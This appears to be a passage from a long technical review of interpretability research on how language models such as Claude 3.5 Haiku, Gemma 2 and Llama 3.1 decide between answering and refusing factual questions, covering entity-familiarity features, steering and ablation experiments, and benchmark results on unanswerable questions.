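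The panel also included models that always produced a confident biography instead of refusing. A misfire that suppresses a refusal is unlikely to explain these biographies, since there is no sign that the models would otherwise have refused. They may have no default refusal, or one too weak to affect their answers.

A model can also hallucinate when its internal state correctly marks an entity as unfamiliar. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separates questions about real entities from questions about fake ones, such as "Capital of Norlandia?". Moving along this direction makes refusal tokens less likely, so the signal that detects the fake entity pushes the model towards making up an answer.

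On these prompts, the part of the activation outside the detection direction is typically about 12 times larger than the part along it. Much of that outside part promotes copying the entity's name, and at layer 25 the model predicts "Nor", the start of "Norlandia", with about 99% probability. The fault here is in the connection between detection and refusal, so improving the model's ability to recognise unfamiliar names wouldn't fix it.

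The Karpathy error may be an associated hallucination, a false answer that draws on real associations with the subject. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes these from unassociated hallucinations and tests whether models can learn to refuse in both cases. After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model also refused new examples of that kind, but it refused only 28% of the questions that led to associated ones. When the training used associated hallucinations, it still refused only 33% of new examples.

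The proposed explanation is that the internal states behind associated hallucinations vary a lot from subject to subject, so no consistent pattern exists that could trigger refusal. This fits reasonably well with the Karpathy case, where the model has real information about him and uses it to make a plausible guess. It also suggests that a single "known" signal shared across all subjects may be too simple to explain these errors.

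To find out how common misfires are, researchers would need to collect many hallucinations without favoring those that produce a clear graph. They could then check how often the known-answer features are active, and how often reducing their activation to the level seen for an unfamiliar name restores a refusal.

### Other defaults in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues list "default" circuits among the structures they saw repeatedly in Haiku. They write that several circuits "appear active 'by default' in certain contexts", and give two examples, the "can't answer" features and the "unknown name" features. Both belong to the circuit described above, so they are weaker evidence for a general pattern than examples from two separate circuits would be.

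The paper describes other behaviours in terms of defaults, though the mechanisms differ. When Haiku completes "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", even though the correct answer is 27. Another feature marks 9 as an intermediate result and inhibits that output. This looks like a default with an inhibitor, but the inhibition is weak in the graph, and Lindsey and colleagues aren't sure it matters in the real model.

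English also appears to be Haiku's default output language. When asked for the opposite of "small", Haiku has features that suppress the English word "large" and promote its equivalents in other languages. Features for English quotation inhibit those features, so here inhibition helps produce the default instead of overriding it. In the bleach-and-ammonia example, features for the danger of the mixture help activate the refusal, so behaviors described as defaults can have different circuits.

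Evidence other than an unfamiliar name, such as an assigned persona, can also make Haiku decline to answer. Isaac Kauvar, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), gave Haiku the persona of a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It correctly answered $3\sqrt{3}$ when given no persona or that of a graduate student.

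In the preschool case, features for role-playing as a child increased the activity of "I don't know" features, as did a feature for hard problems. The hard-problem feature was also active with the graduate-student persona, so it wasn't enough on its own to make Haiku decline. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the preschool persona answered, and steering it upwards on that question made a refusal more likely.

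This is a preliminary result from one attribution graph, and it isn't clear that the "I don't know" features are the same as the "can't answer" features. It does show that Haiku can activate "I don't know" features when it has the answer. Kauvar also used Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the result doesn't help establish whether newer Claude models have the same circuit.

The known-answer circuit affects whether Haiku answers a question, based on what it seems to know. Lindsey and colleagues think the circuit could support a simple kind of metacognition, but they can't tell whether it reflects deeper awareness of the model's knowledge or a plausible guess based on which names are familiar, though the Karpathy error suggests a guess.

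A further reason for caution is that Haiku can perform a calculation without being able to report how it did so. In another example from Lindsey and colleagues, it adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it describes the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that more advanced models may have more sophisticated metacognitive circuits.

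## Features for known and unknown entities in open models

Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can't rerun the interventions on its known-answer circuit. Before the Haiku work, Ferrando and colleagues had searched Gemma 2, an open model, for features that distinguish known from unknown entities. They started from thousands of entities, while the Haiku work started from two names, Jordan and Batkin.

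### How the researchers found the features

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It lists attributes for each, such as a player's birthplace and teams or a film's director and cast. They gave Gemma prompts such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and compared its completions with Wikidata, allowing for small differences in spelling.

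An entity counts as known if Gemma gets at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if Gemma gets all of them wrong. The researchers discarded the rest. The labels therefore depend on what Gemma can recall rather than on how famous the entity is. They are imperfect, because Gemma can guess the genre of a film that wasn't in its training data, or recall facts about a player that the prompts don't cover.

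For every feature in every layer, the researchers then recorded how often it was active on the last token of the name. The separation score of feature $j$ is the difference between two of these frequencies:

$$s_j^{\text{known}} = f_j^{\text{known}} - f_j^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that is active on 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7 for detecting known entities, the difference between the two rates. Its score for detecting unknown entities is the same number with the sign reversed. In Gemma 2 2B, the best scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 of 26 and then level off.

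A feature might separate known players from unknown ones only because it responds to basketball. To find general features, the researchers scored each one by its worst result across the four entity types, $\min_t s_{j,t}$, and kept the feature with the highest minimum. A feature that scores 0.9 on films and 0.1 on cities therefore gets at most 0.1. They also excluded any feature that was active on more than 2% of random tokens. The selected features are a known-entity feature in layer 13 and an unknown-entity feature in layer 15.

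Ferrando and colleagues found almost no correlation on ordinary web text between the activity of either feature and the probability of the token (at most 0.07 in any of the three models they studied). They tested this because famous names are easier to predict, so the features might only track how predictable a name's tokens are.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the known-entity and unknown-entity features as detectors on 800 held-out entities. They used AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where chance is 0.5. The known-entity feature scored 0.874 and the unknown-entity feature 0.745, so the second is a fairly mediocre detector.

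Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of them and the known-entity feature on 6%, so neither was active on at least 41%. Asking the chat model about the songs that activated neither feature would be an easy way to test how the circuit behaves without either signal, though other features might still encode whether a song is known.

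### Steering refusals

For the steering experiments, Ferrando and colleagues switched to the chat model and turned the prompts into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?" They asked 100 questions about unknown entities and counted refusals by searching for standard phrases in the replies.

Adding the unknown-entity direction raised the refusal rate to almost 100%. Adding the known-entity direction lowered the rate only slightly, and removing the unknown-entity direction from the weights lowered it sharply.

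The known-entity direction can still change individual replies. The unmodified model declined to answer when asked for the birthdate of a made-up player called Wilson Brown. When the known-entity feature was increased, the model described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

Gemma's responses vary erratically with steering strength. Without steering, Gemma gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to the model. It declined to answer at strengths from 200 to 400, called him a professional soccer player at 500, and declined again at 600. From 700 upwards, most replies began with stray characters. Che and Li replicated the main result, though less dramatically. In their test on 400 questions about unknown entities, steering at a strength of 400 raised refusals from 33% to 79%.

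### Which wiring the asymmetry favours

If refusal came from a pure default-and-inhibit circuit, adding the "known" signal $K$ when the model is asked about an unknown entity should eliminate refusals. If refusal were a pure triggered response, only changes to the "unknown" signal $U$ should affect it. The results in Gemma are much closer to the second pattern.

One reason to discount this is that Gemma answered many of the questions before any steering, so refusals had less room to fall than to rise. From Che and Li's baseline of 33%, the refusal rate could rise by 67 percentage points but fall by only 33. Llama 3.1 8B is a better test because it declined most questions about unknown entities before steering. Adding its known-entity feature didn't reduce refusals either, so lack of room can't be the whole explanation.

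A single known-entity feature may also carry only a small part of the "known" signal, as the identified groups probably did in Haiku. Adding that feature would then have little effect, even if recognition normally suppressed refusal strongly.

The nested circuit, in which $K$ suppresses $U$ and $U$ drives refusal, is also possible, because the known-entity feature is two layers before the unknown-entity feature and could act on it. But if the known-entity feature were the main suppressor of the unknown-entity feature, adding it should have cut refusals about as much as removing the unknown-entity direction did. The steering results therefore favour a triggered response, assuming that each feature captures its whole signal.

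### The effect on heads that fetch attributes

The unknown-entity feature could also cause refusals indirectly, by making it harder for the model to find an answer. When Gemma completes a statement about a known entity, early attention heads combine the tokens of the entity's name at the last one. Later heads copy facts about the entity from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

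Ferrando and colleagues located these heads with activation patching between prompts about known and unknown entities. Two of them, head 5 in layer 18 and head 3 in layer 20, matter across entity types. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, the layer-18 head promotes "Clippers" and "Raptors", teams he played for, and the layer-20 head promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

Both heads attend more to the names of known entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduces this attention, even when the entity is known, and adding the known-entity direction increases it. Ferrando and colleagues compared all later heads using a strength of 100, at most a quarter of the strength used in the refusal experiments.

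They also compared each feature with ten random features from the same layer:

| Model | Known-entity feature raised attention more | Unknown-entity feature lowered attention more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The weak result in the 9B model may reflect the choice of feature, since its second-best unknown-entity feature passed 9 of 10 comparisons.

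This makes the steering evidence harder to interpret. If the later heads retrieve less information, the answer gets less support, and the model can decline even if its tendency to decline hasn't increased. That could be why Gemma declined to say where LeBron James was born when Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-entity direction. It is a less likely explanation for refusals about unknown entities, because the heads have little to retrieve anyway.

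Steering with the same directions has a small effect on Gemma's answers about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked it whether it was sure it knew a given entity, and compared the logits for "Yes" and "No". Steering with the unknown-entity direction shifted the logits towards "No" for known entities, and steering with the known-entity direction shifted them towards "Yes" for unknown ones. But Gemma favoured "Yes" even for unknown entities before any steering, so its answers were a poor guide to what it could recall.

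Refusal steering also works in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but the effects are smaller than in the 2B model. The near-100% figure comes from the 2B model, the smallest of the three, so it may not generalise.

### A separate feature for uncertainty

A model may recognise an entity and still get a particular fact wrong, as Haiku did with Karpathy. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal of such errors in Gemma 2B, an older and smaller chat model. They removed every question the model declined, then compared feature activations just before the start of correct and incorrect answers.

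The best feature in layer 13 of 18 separates errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 73.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. On ordinary text, it activates on statements that something, such as the cause of a fire, is undisclosed or still under investigation. It also raises the logits of words related to being unknown.

This signal is present on questions the model goes on to answer wrongly, so it evidently isn't enough to make the model decline. Ferrando and colleagues report no steering experiment with it, and with an AUROC of 73, it would miss many errors. Still, the signal suggests that recognising a name and judging whether an answer is likely to be right depend on at least partly different features.

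### When detection doesn't lead to refusal

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports a much larger gap between detecting an unfamiliar entity and declining to answer. The experiments use the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, with 50 questions about invented things and 50 about real ones. The perfect separation mentioned earlier holds from layer 5 onwards, but the model still makes up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

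One attention head also separates obscure real entities from common ones with an AUROC of 0.993, which suggests that the model responds to more than odd spelling, though strange-sounding names might still explain the perfect score.

The study proposes a geometric explanation. It builds a refusal direction by taking the output weights for words that often open a refusal, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracting those for words such as "Yes" and "The". It builds a detection direction in the same way, subtracting the weights for confident openers such as "Paris" and "Tokyo" from those for cautious openers such as "Unfortunately". The cosine between the two directions is 0.12, an angle of about 83°. A detection direction computed from the average difference in activations has a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction. Both cosines are small, although they are larger in magnitude than the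 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in this model.

Several interventions on the components that distinguish real from invented entities also failed. A feature in layer 22 was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it by a factor of up to 50 did not change refusals. Ablating the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best distinguish the two groups also had no effect.

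The failure was only partial. Adding the detection direction built from output words cut made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%. On a smaller set of 20 invented entities, it raised refusals from 12 to 17, and rotating it 15° towards the refusal direction raised them to 18.

On a harder, held-out set, the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora". The answer got worse on only one of 55 questions about real entities. Without results for the unrotated direction on the same questions, we can't tell how much the rotation helped.

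### What an angle can tell us

An angle of 83° sounds as if it should rule out steering, but it measures only part of the effect. Suppose we add a direction $d$ with strength $\alpha$ at some layer, and let $w$ be the output direction for refusal. Ignoring the rescaling at the end of the model, the change in the refusal score is approximately

$$\Delta \approx \alpha\,\big(w\cdot d + w\cdot Jd\big)$$

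where $J$ describes how all the later layers respond to a small change. The angle only tells us about $w\cdot d$, the part that travels directly to the output. A later MLP can read $d$ and write along $w$ even if the two are perpendicular, and this contributes to $w\cdot Jd$. The earlier the layer, the more opportunity there is for such a conversion.

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) calculated a familiarity direction at layer 30 of Gemma-4-12B from the average difference in activations between well-known athletes and obscure or invented ones. Its cosine with a refusal direction at layer 44 was −0.14, so the two were nearly perpendicular. Subtracting the familiarity direction still raised refusals on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, and adding it cut refusals on obscure or invented athletes from 73% to 0%. Random directions of equal size never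 produced a refusal and mostly ruined the output.

Brzezinka's result also weakens the case for a general asymmetry, because here familiarity suppressed refusal completely. But a known-minus-unknown direction changes both $K$ and $U$, so the result doesn't show whether refusal is a suppressed default or a triggered response. The experiment covered only 42 athletes in each group, and Brzezinka tested the direction on the same athletes used to calculate it.

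*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* concludes that the angle doesn't predict whether steering will work. Gemma's behaviour is stronger evidence of a gap between detection and control, because the model usually answers questions about invented entities even though its activations distinguish them perfectly from real ones.

### Layer, token position and strength

The studies intervened in very different ways, so they disagree less about Gemma than their headline results suggest. Intervention strengths in this table are relative to the length of the residual-stream vector unless otherwise noted.

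| Study and direction | Layer | Tokens changed | Strength | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues, unknown-entity feature | 15 | End of name and end of prompt | About 2 | Rose to almost 100% |
| Che and Li, same feature | 15 | End of name to end of prompt | About 2 | Rose from 33% to 79% |
| Che and Li, same feature | 15 | End of name only | Activation reached by the steering above | Rose 12 points |
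| Che and Li, same feature | 15 | End of name only | Top of natural range | Rose 1.5 points |
| *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, detection direction | 20–25 | During generation | About 0.2 | Made-up answers fell from about 70% to 40% |
| Brzezinka, familiarity direction (Gemma-4-12B) | 30 | Every token | About 0.13 | Fell from 73% to 0% |

Token position matters. Che and Li set the unknown-entity feature to the same extreme value in both of their high-strength experiments. Refusals rose by 46 points when they changed every token from the name to the end of the prompt, but by only 12 when they changed the name alone. The two experiments used different questions, but the gap is so large that most of the published effect probably comes from tokens after the name.

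This may also be why amplifying the layer-22 feature did nothing. Multiplying the feature's activation by 50 has no effect on tokens where that activation is zero. Ferrando and colleagues instead added the direction to the final tokens of the prompt, whether or not the feature was active there.

Layer 22 may also be too late, because the heads in layers 18 and 20 have already fetched what they can from the name. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports that removing all attention from layer 17 onwards left Gemma's behaviour largely intact. Refusals of invented entities rose from 60% to 75%, and correct answers about real ones fell only from 100% to 95%. Most of the information about the name had apparently moved to the end of the prompt before layer 17. This suggests that the two attribute-fetching heads are not essential, at least on easy questions like these.

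No experiment varies only the layer, so the layer's effect is uncertain. Strength has a clearer effect within Gemma 2 2B, where Ferrando and colleagues steered about ten times more strongly than *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* did. But Brzezinka eliminated refusals at an even lower relative strength by steering at every token with a direction computed from average activations. High strength therefore isn't always necessary, and it may compensate for a direction that captures little of the signal.

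### The same features at natural values

Strong steering shows what a direction can do, whereas the wiring question is about what it normally does. Che and Li addressed this by swapping feature values between 148 matched pairs of questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Gemma declined more often on the unknown ones, by 27.7 percentage points. For each swap, they calculated the share of this gap that it reproduced or removed:

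$$\rho = \frac{\text{change in refusals caused by the swap}}{\text{natural difference in refusals}}$$

The four swaps correspond to adding and removing $K$ and $U$. If each feature carried its whole signal, the two pure wirings would predict opposite results:

| Swap | Default-and-inhibit | Triggered response | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the known-entity feature on a known name | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
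| Raise the known-entity feature on an unknown name | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Raise the unknown-entity feature on a known name | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Lower the unknown-entity feature on an unknown name | 0 | 1 | 0.07 |

None of the measured values differs significantly from zero. The asymmetry that favoured a triggered response has disappeared, and the largest effect now comes from the known-entity feature. I therefore consider the steering asymmetry weak evidence about Gemma's normal circuitry. The swaps don't support a default-and-inhibit circuit either.

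The attention effect has a similar problem. Che and Li asked the same questions using either an entity's common name or a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the full residual stream from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the known-entity feature's value recovered none. At its natural values, this feature doesn't seem to be what lets Gemma retrieve facts.

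The removal experiment by Ferrando and colleagues is harder to dismiss because it didn't push the feature to an extreme value. It blocked the unknown-entity direction in every layer and on every token, whereas Che and Li changed one layer and one token. When Che and Li tested a different direction, one for refusing instructions, removing it in one place lowered refusals by 6 points and removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. The unknown-entity direction may therefore contribute to refusals in many places in the model. But blocking it everywhere would also remove anything else that components write along it, and Ferrando and colleagues ran random controls only for steering.

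### Familiarity beyond a single feature

Familiarity itself does seem to affect refusals at natural values. Che and Li also took the average difference in activations between known and unknown entities at layer 15, in both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated the swaps with that direction. The results were much larger, but they differed between the models:

| Model | Unknown value placed in a known question | Known value placed in an unknown question |
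|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Gemma's pattern looks like an AND gate. Removing the unfamiliarity signal prevents many refusals, but adding it usually isn't enough to cause one, so refusal apparently also needs something else. Llama's pattern looks more like an OR gate, in which the signal is nearly enough by itself but other signals can replace it when it is missing.

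Another test fits the Llama explanation less well. Che and Li made unknown entities look familiar at layer 12, then restored the direction to its natural value at layer 15. This reversed only 26% of the effect, less than we would expect if the direction were one input to a simple OR gate. The gates are best treated as rough descriptions of both models.

*Entity-Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also found no compact set of recognition features. It used transcoders on the base model to identify 106 features that were active for Michael Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of their invented counterparts. Ablating all 106 lowered the probability of the correct answer by 1.8%, less than the 7% average for 535 random features.

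Boosting features had a larger effect. Activating 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin on the Batkin prompt, at twice their normal strength, raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the top answer. At five times their normal strength, the effect vanished and the most likely word was "course". The increase at twice normal strength is weak evidence about recognition because many of those features presumably carry facts about Jordan, including his sport.

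These results make the separation score look less suitable for finding a circuit. The score selects the features that best distinguish known from unknown entities. But if the model represents familiarity across many features, the best single detector may not be an important cause of refusal.

### Changing the language of the question

A familiarity signal might depend more on the question's wording than on the entity. Brzezinka tested this by training classifiers on activations from Polish questions, then applying them to English questions with the same names, and the reverse. The six models came from Gemma-4 and Bielik, a family of models built for Polish. When applied to the other language, the classifiers kept 96–101% of their AUROC for separating well-known entities from invented ones.

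The names were identical in both languages, so the test shows only that the signal survives a change in the surrounding words. When Brzezinka also switched to entities absent from the classifiers' training data, the Bielik models still retained 98–100%, but the two Gemma-4 models fell to 74–93%. Part of what the Gemma-4 classifiers learned was therefore specific to particular names or the language of the question.

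## Evidence that answering, not declining, is the default

In Haiku, a push to decline seems to be present in every dialogue, and some hallucinations occur because something wrongly suppresses it. Two studies from late 2026 describe nearly the reverse. Nguyen and colleagues found that chat models develop a push to answer in their earlier layers, while the push to decline appears late and often fails to override it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) concluded that a small Qwen model attempts an answer by default and declines only when something triggers a refusal.

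### How often the models answer when they shouldn't

Nguyen and colleagues studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral 3 and Phi-4 families. They used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are about things nobody knows, such as future events and unsolved problems. Those in SQuAD 2.0 are about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. MuSiQue questions require several documents, and the unanswerable ones are missing one of them.

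They scored each question by the margin between the strongest answering token and the strongest abstaining token. The abstention set has 17 tokens, including "I", "Sorry" and "Unanswerable", and every other token counts as beginning an answer. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, so the models' outputs reflect whether a question has an answer. Yet the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

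The models also made the opposite error about as often. Averaging the results over the ten models gives:

| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 10% | 42% |
| All three | 27% | 29% |

If these models generally leaned towards answering, we'd expect them to wrongly answer more often than they wrongly decline. They did on KUQ and SQuAD 2.0, but on MuSiQue they wrongly declined four times as often as they wrongly answered. Evidence for an answering default therefore has to come from the models' internals.

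### Finding the components that matter

Nguyen and colleagues adapted a method from *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) to find the attention heads and MLPs behind the decision. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Researchers freeze the model's weights and train only the gates to improve performance on a task.

The gates are then trained further in two separate runs, one with a slight pressure to open every gate and the other with a slight pressure to close them. A gate stays open in both runs if its head helps with the task, and stays closed in both if its head interferes. The gates of irrelevant heads open in one run and close in the other.

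Nguyen and colleagues added gates for MLPs and used this loss, where $\Delta(x)$ is the margin on question $x$, $y$ is 1 for answerable questions and 0 for unanswerable ones, and $B$ is the number of questions in a batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_x (2y-1)\,\Delta(x)$$

Reducing this loss raises the margin on answerable questions and lowers it on unanswerable ones. Between 2% and 12% of each model's components (median 5.2%) consistently resisted the pressure in one direction or the other. Nguyen and colleagues call these components the commit-abstain circuit. Summing only their contributions gives the right sign for the margin on 88% of questions.

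They describe components whose gates stay open as promoting commitment, meaning an answer, and components whose gates stay closed as promoting abstention. The labels reflect how a component's average contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not which way it pushes. The third row below is an example from Nguyen and colleagues, and the others are illustrations:

| Component | Answerable | Unanswerable | Difference | Label |
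|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports an answer the model has found | +3 | 0 | +3 | Answer-promoting |
| Pushes to decline, but only on unanswerable questions | 0 | −3 | +3 | Answer-promoting |
| Pushes to answer, mostly on unanswerable questions | +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |
| Pushes to decline on every question | −2 | −2 | 0 | Irrelevant |

The last row matters most for the question of defaults. A constant push cancels out of the difference, just as $b$ did when we compared a known name with an unknown one. The method would therefore discard a component that always pushed to decline, or one that always pushed to answer.

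Haiku's "can't answer" features might look like the second row under this method. They are strongly active when Haiku lacks an answer and nearly inactive when it has one, so a component that carried them could be labeled answer-promoting.

### Early answers and late refusals

In all ten models, answer-promoting components are more common in the earlier layers. By 60% of the way through a model, they outnumber abstention-promoting components by roughly 2.7 to 1 on average. The ratio falls to 1.8 to 1 by 80%, and by the end the two groups are nearly equal in number.

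The running total of contributions to the margin is better evidence of an answering default because it doesn't depend on the labels. On unanswerable questions, it increasingly favours answering until about 80% of the way through, whether the model goes on to answer or decline. The total then falls sharply if the model declines, but if the model answers, it keeps rising until about 90% and then drops a little.

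Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate because the late correction is too weak to overcome the earlier build-up. This reasonably describes the totals, but early contributions don't count for more than later ones. In the residual stream, a late contribution of −5 fully cancels an early one of +5.

An early push towards answering is also compatible with refusal being the default. On the Batkin prompt, sports features in Haiku promoted guessing a sport, while a stronger pathway promoted the apology. Any model that searches for an answer while also determining whether to give one could show the same early push.

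The decomposition can't reveal inhibition between features either, because it measures only what each component writes directly towards the output tokens. If a "known" signal does nothing but suppress a refusal feature, its own contribution to the margin is zero, and we see only that the component carrying the refusal contributes less on some questions. We would see the same thing if nothing had triggered the refusal.

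### What ablation and amplification showed

Ablating the answer-promoting components flipped 32% of all held-out questions from declining to answering, and only 3% the other way. If these components pushed models to answer, ablating them should have caused more refusals. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Its AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the researchers ablated the same number of random components.

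The models varied widely around this average. In five of the ten, at least 45% of questions flipped from declining to answering. Llama 3.1 8B had declined a little over 60% of the held-out questions, and 60% of all questions flipped, so it now answered almost every question it had declined. But in Gemma 3 4B, more questions flipped to declining (12.5%) than to answering (7.3%).

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to these components maintaining the difference in margin between the two kinds of question. The second row of the table of labels suggests, more specifically, that some "answer-promoting" components in fact produce the refusals. Removing them would make the model answer and also eliminate the separation, as happened in several models. Both Haiku's circuit and an ordinary triggered refusal could produce this result.

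Ablating the abstention-promoting components had a weaker effect, in the expected direction. Responses flipped from declining to answering on about 17% of questions and from answering to declining on 8%, and the AUROC fell by only 0.03.

The researchers also amplified each group by multiplying its outputs. At three times normal strength, the effects were close to mirror images:

| Group amplified | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
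|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 30% |
| Answer-promoting | 21% | 42% |
| Abstention-promoting | 42% | 20% |

These results fit the labels much better than the ablation did, and they count against the idea that the answer-promoting group mainly supplies refusals. Amplifying a component that promotes refusals on unanswerable questions should have reduced the number answered, but the number rose. Oddly, removing and amplifying the same components both lead to more answers. One explanation is that any large disturbance has this effect.

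The symmetry disappeared at more extreme strengths. Amplifying the answer-promoting components 100 times nearly eliminated wrongful refusals in eight of the ten models. In those eight models, amplifying the abstention-promoting components by the same factor left the rate of wrongful answers within about two percentage points of its original level. In Qwen 3.5 4B, for example, the rate fell from 38% to 15% at three times normal strength, then returned to 38% at 100 times. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the abstention signal isn't strong enough to guarantee a refusal by itself.

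There is a less interesting explanation. Before each later step, the model rescales the residual stream, so a hugely amplified output $h$ drowns out everything else in the stream, $R$:

$$\frac{R+\alpha h}{\text{RMS}(R+\alpha h)} \approx \frac{h}{\text{RMS}(h)} \quad \text{when } \alpha \text{ is very large}$$

Here RMS is the root mean square of the vector's entries. By this point the model has lost nearly all information about the question and may output almost any token. Any token other than the 17 that begin an abstention counts as an answer. Qwen3-1.7B has about 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so a token picked at random would count as an abstention only about once in 9,000 times.

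In both experiments, nearly every tested question was counted as answered, which is what we would expect if the model had broken down. The two Gemma models are partial exceptions. In Gemma 3 12B, amplifying the abstention-promoting components to an extreme degree cut wrongful answers from 28% to 11%, so they apparently still promote refusal at that strength.

The same problem could affect the ablation results, since a damaged model that starts its reply with an irrelevant word also counts as answering. Random ablation is a useful control for the AUROC, but Nguyen and colleagues don't report which way it flipped the models' decisions. Reading the ablated models' replies would help separate confident answers from damaged output.

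### Does the margin favour answering?

For an undisturbed model, comparing 17 tokens with the rest of the vocabulary is mostly fair. The models always output their most likely token, so the sign of the margin depends only on whether that token is one of the 17.

Taking the maximum can even bias the margin towards declining. If a model gives "I" a probability of 30% and each of seven sports 10%, the margin favours declining, although 70% of the probability is on naming a sport. A model that is likely to guess, but whose probability is spread over several guesses, would therefore look more cautious than it is.

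A bigger risk is that the 17 tokens leave out a common way of declining. Most of the refusals Kazei collected from Qwen3-1.7B begin with "As", such as in "As of my knowledge cutoff", and "As" isn't in the set. This probably matters little for the ten models in the main study, because the first token matched the full reply in nearly all cases. Expanding the set to as many as 36 tokens also hardly changed the size of the circuit or the effect of ablation on AUROC.

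### Unanswerable questions are not unknown names

The Haiku and Gemma studies used questions about names the models didn't recognise. Most of Nguyen and colleagues' questions are unanswerable for other reasons, and answering them isn't always a mistake.

One KUQ question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B replied that data sharing and patient engagement can improve it. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a failure to abstain, though it seems fairly reasonable. According to a SQuAD 2.0 passage, many of the Labour Party's key figures lost their seats in the Scottish Parliament. The question is whose key figures returned, and Ministral 3B replied that Labour's did not. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a failure too, although the reply corrects the question's false premise.

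These are only two examples, so we can't tell how many of the 27% are similar. But they show that the figure is not a hallucination rate in the sense of fluent answers that are false or unsupported.

KUQ's answerable and unanswerable questions also differ in style, because the answerable ones come from quiz-style datasets, while KUQ's creators wrote the unanswerable ones separately. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that saw only the words in each question, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94. A component that responds differently to the two groups may therefore be detecting their style.

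It is also unclear how far different kinds of unanswerable question share an internal signal. Kamiński and colleagues, who consider the question unresolved, trained classifiers on the activations of six models. Classifiers trained on one passage-based dataset worked fairly well on another, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.90, but those trained on SelfAware, a dataset of questions with no known answer, performed close to chance on maths problems with missing information (0.46 to 0.57). When the researchers removed the part of the activations that wording could predict, AUROCs on those maths problems rose above 0.65 in three of the six models.

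Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, made a more direct comparison with unknown names, using pairs of questions that differ as little as possible. In one pair, both questions ask when *Casino Royale* came out, but only one specifies the 2006 film. In another, both ask who wrote a novel, but one of the novels is invented. They averaged the differences in activations to get one direction for ambiguity and another for invented entities.

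In Qwen3-4B, the cosine between the two directions was 0.16 at the layers where each worked best. That is well above the roughly 0.02 we'd expect by chance, but the directions are still about 81° apart. Subtracting the ambiguity direction also made the model less likely to decline questions about invented entities. The two kinds of refusal therefore seem to share some mechanisms, but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

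### Llama 3.1 8B on different kinds of question

Llama 3.1 8B seems to detect unanswerable questions and answer them anyway. On SelfAware, a linear classifier using the model's layer-15 activations distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. Yet the model declines only 24% of the unanswerable questions. Predicting from the activations whether it will correctly decline is much harder, with a best balanced accuracy of 74.1%.

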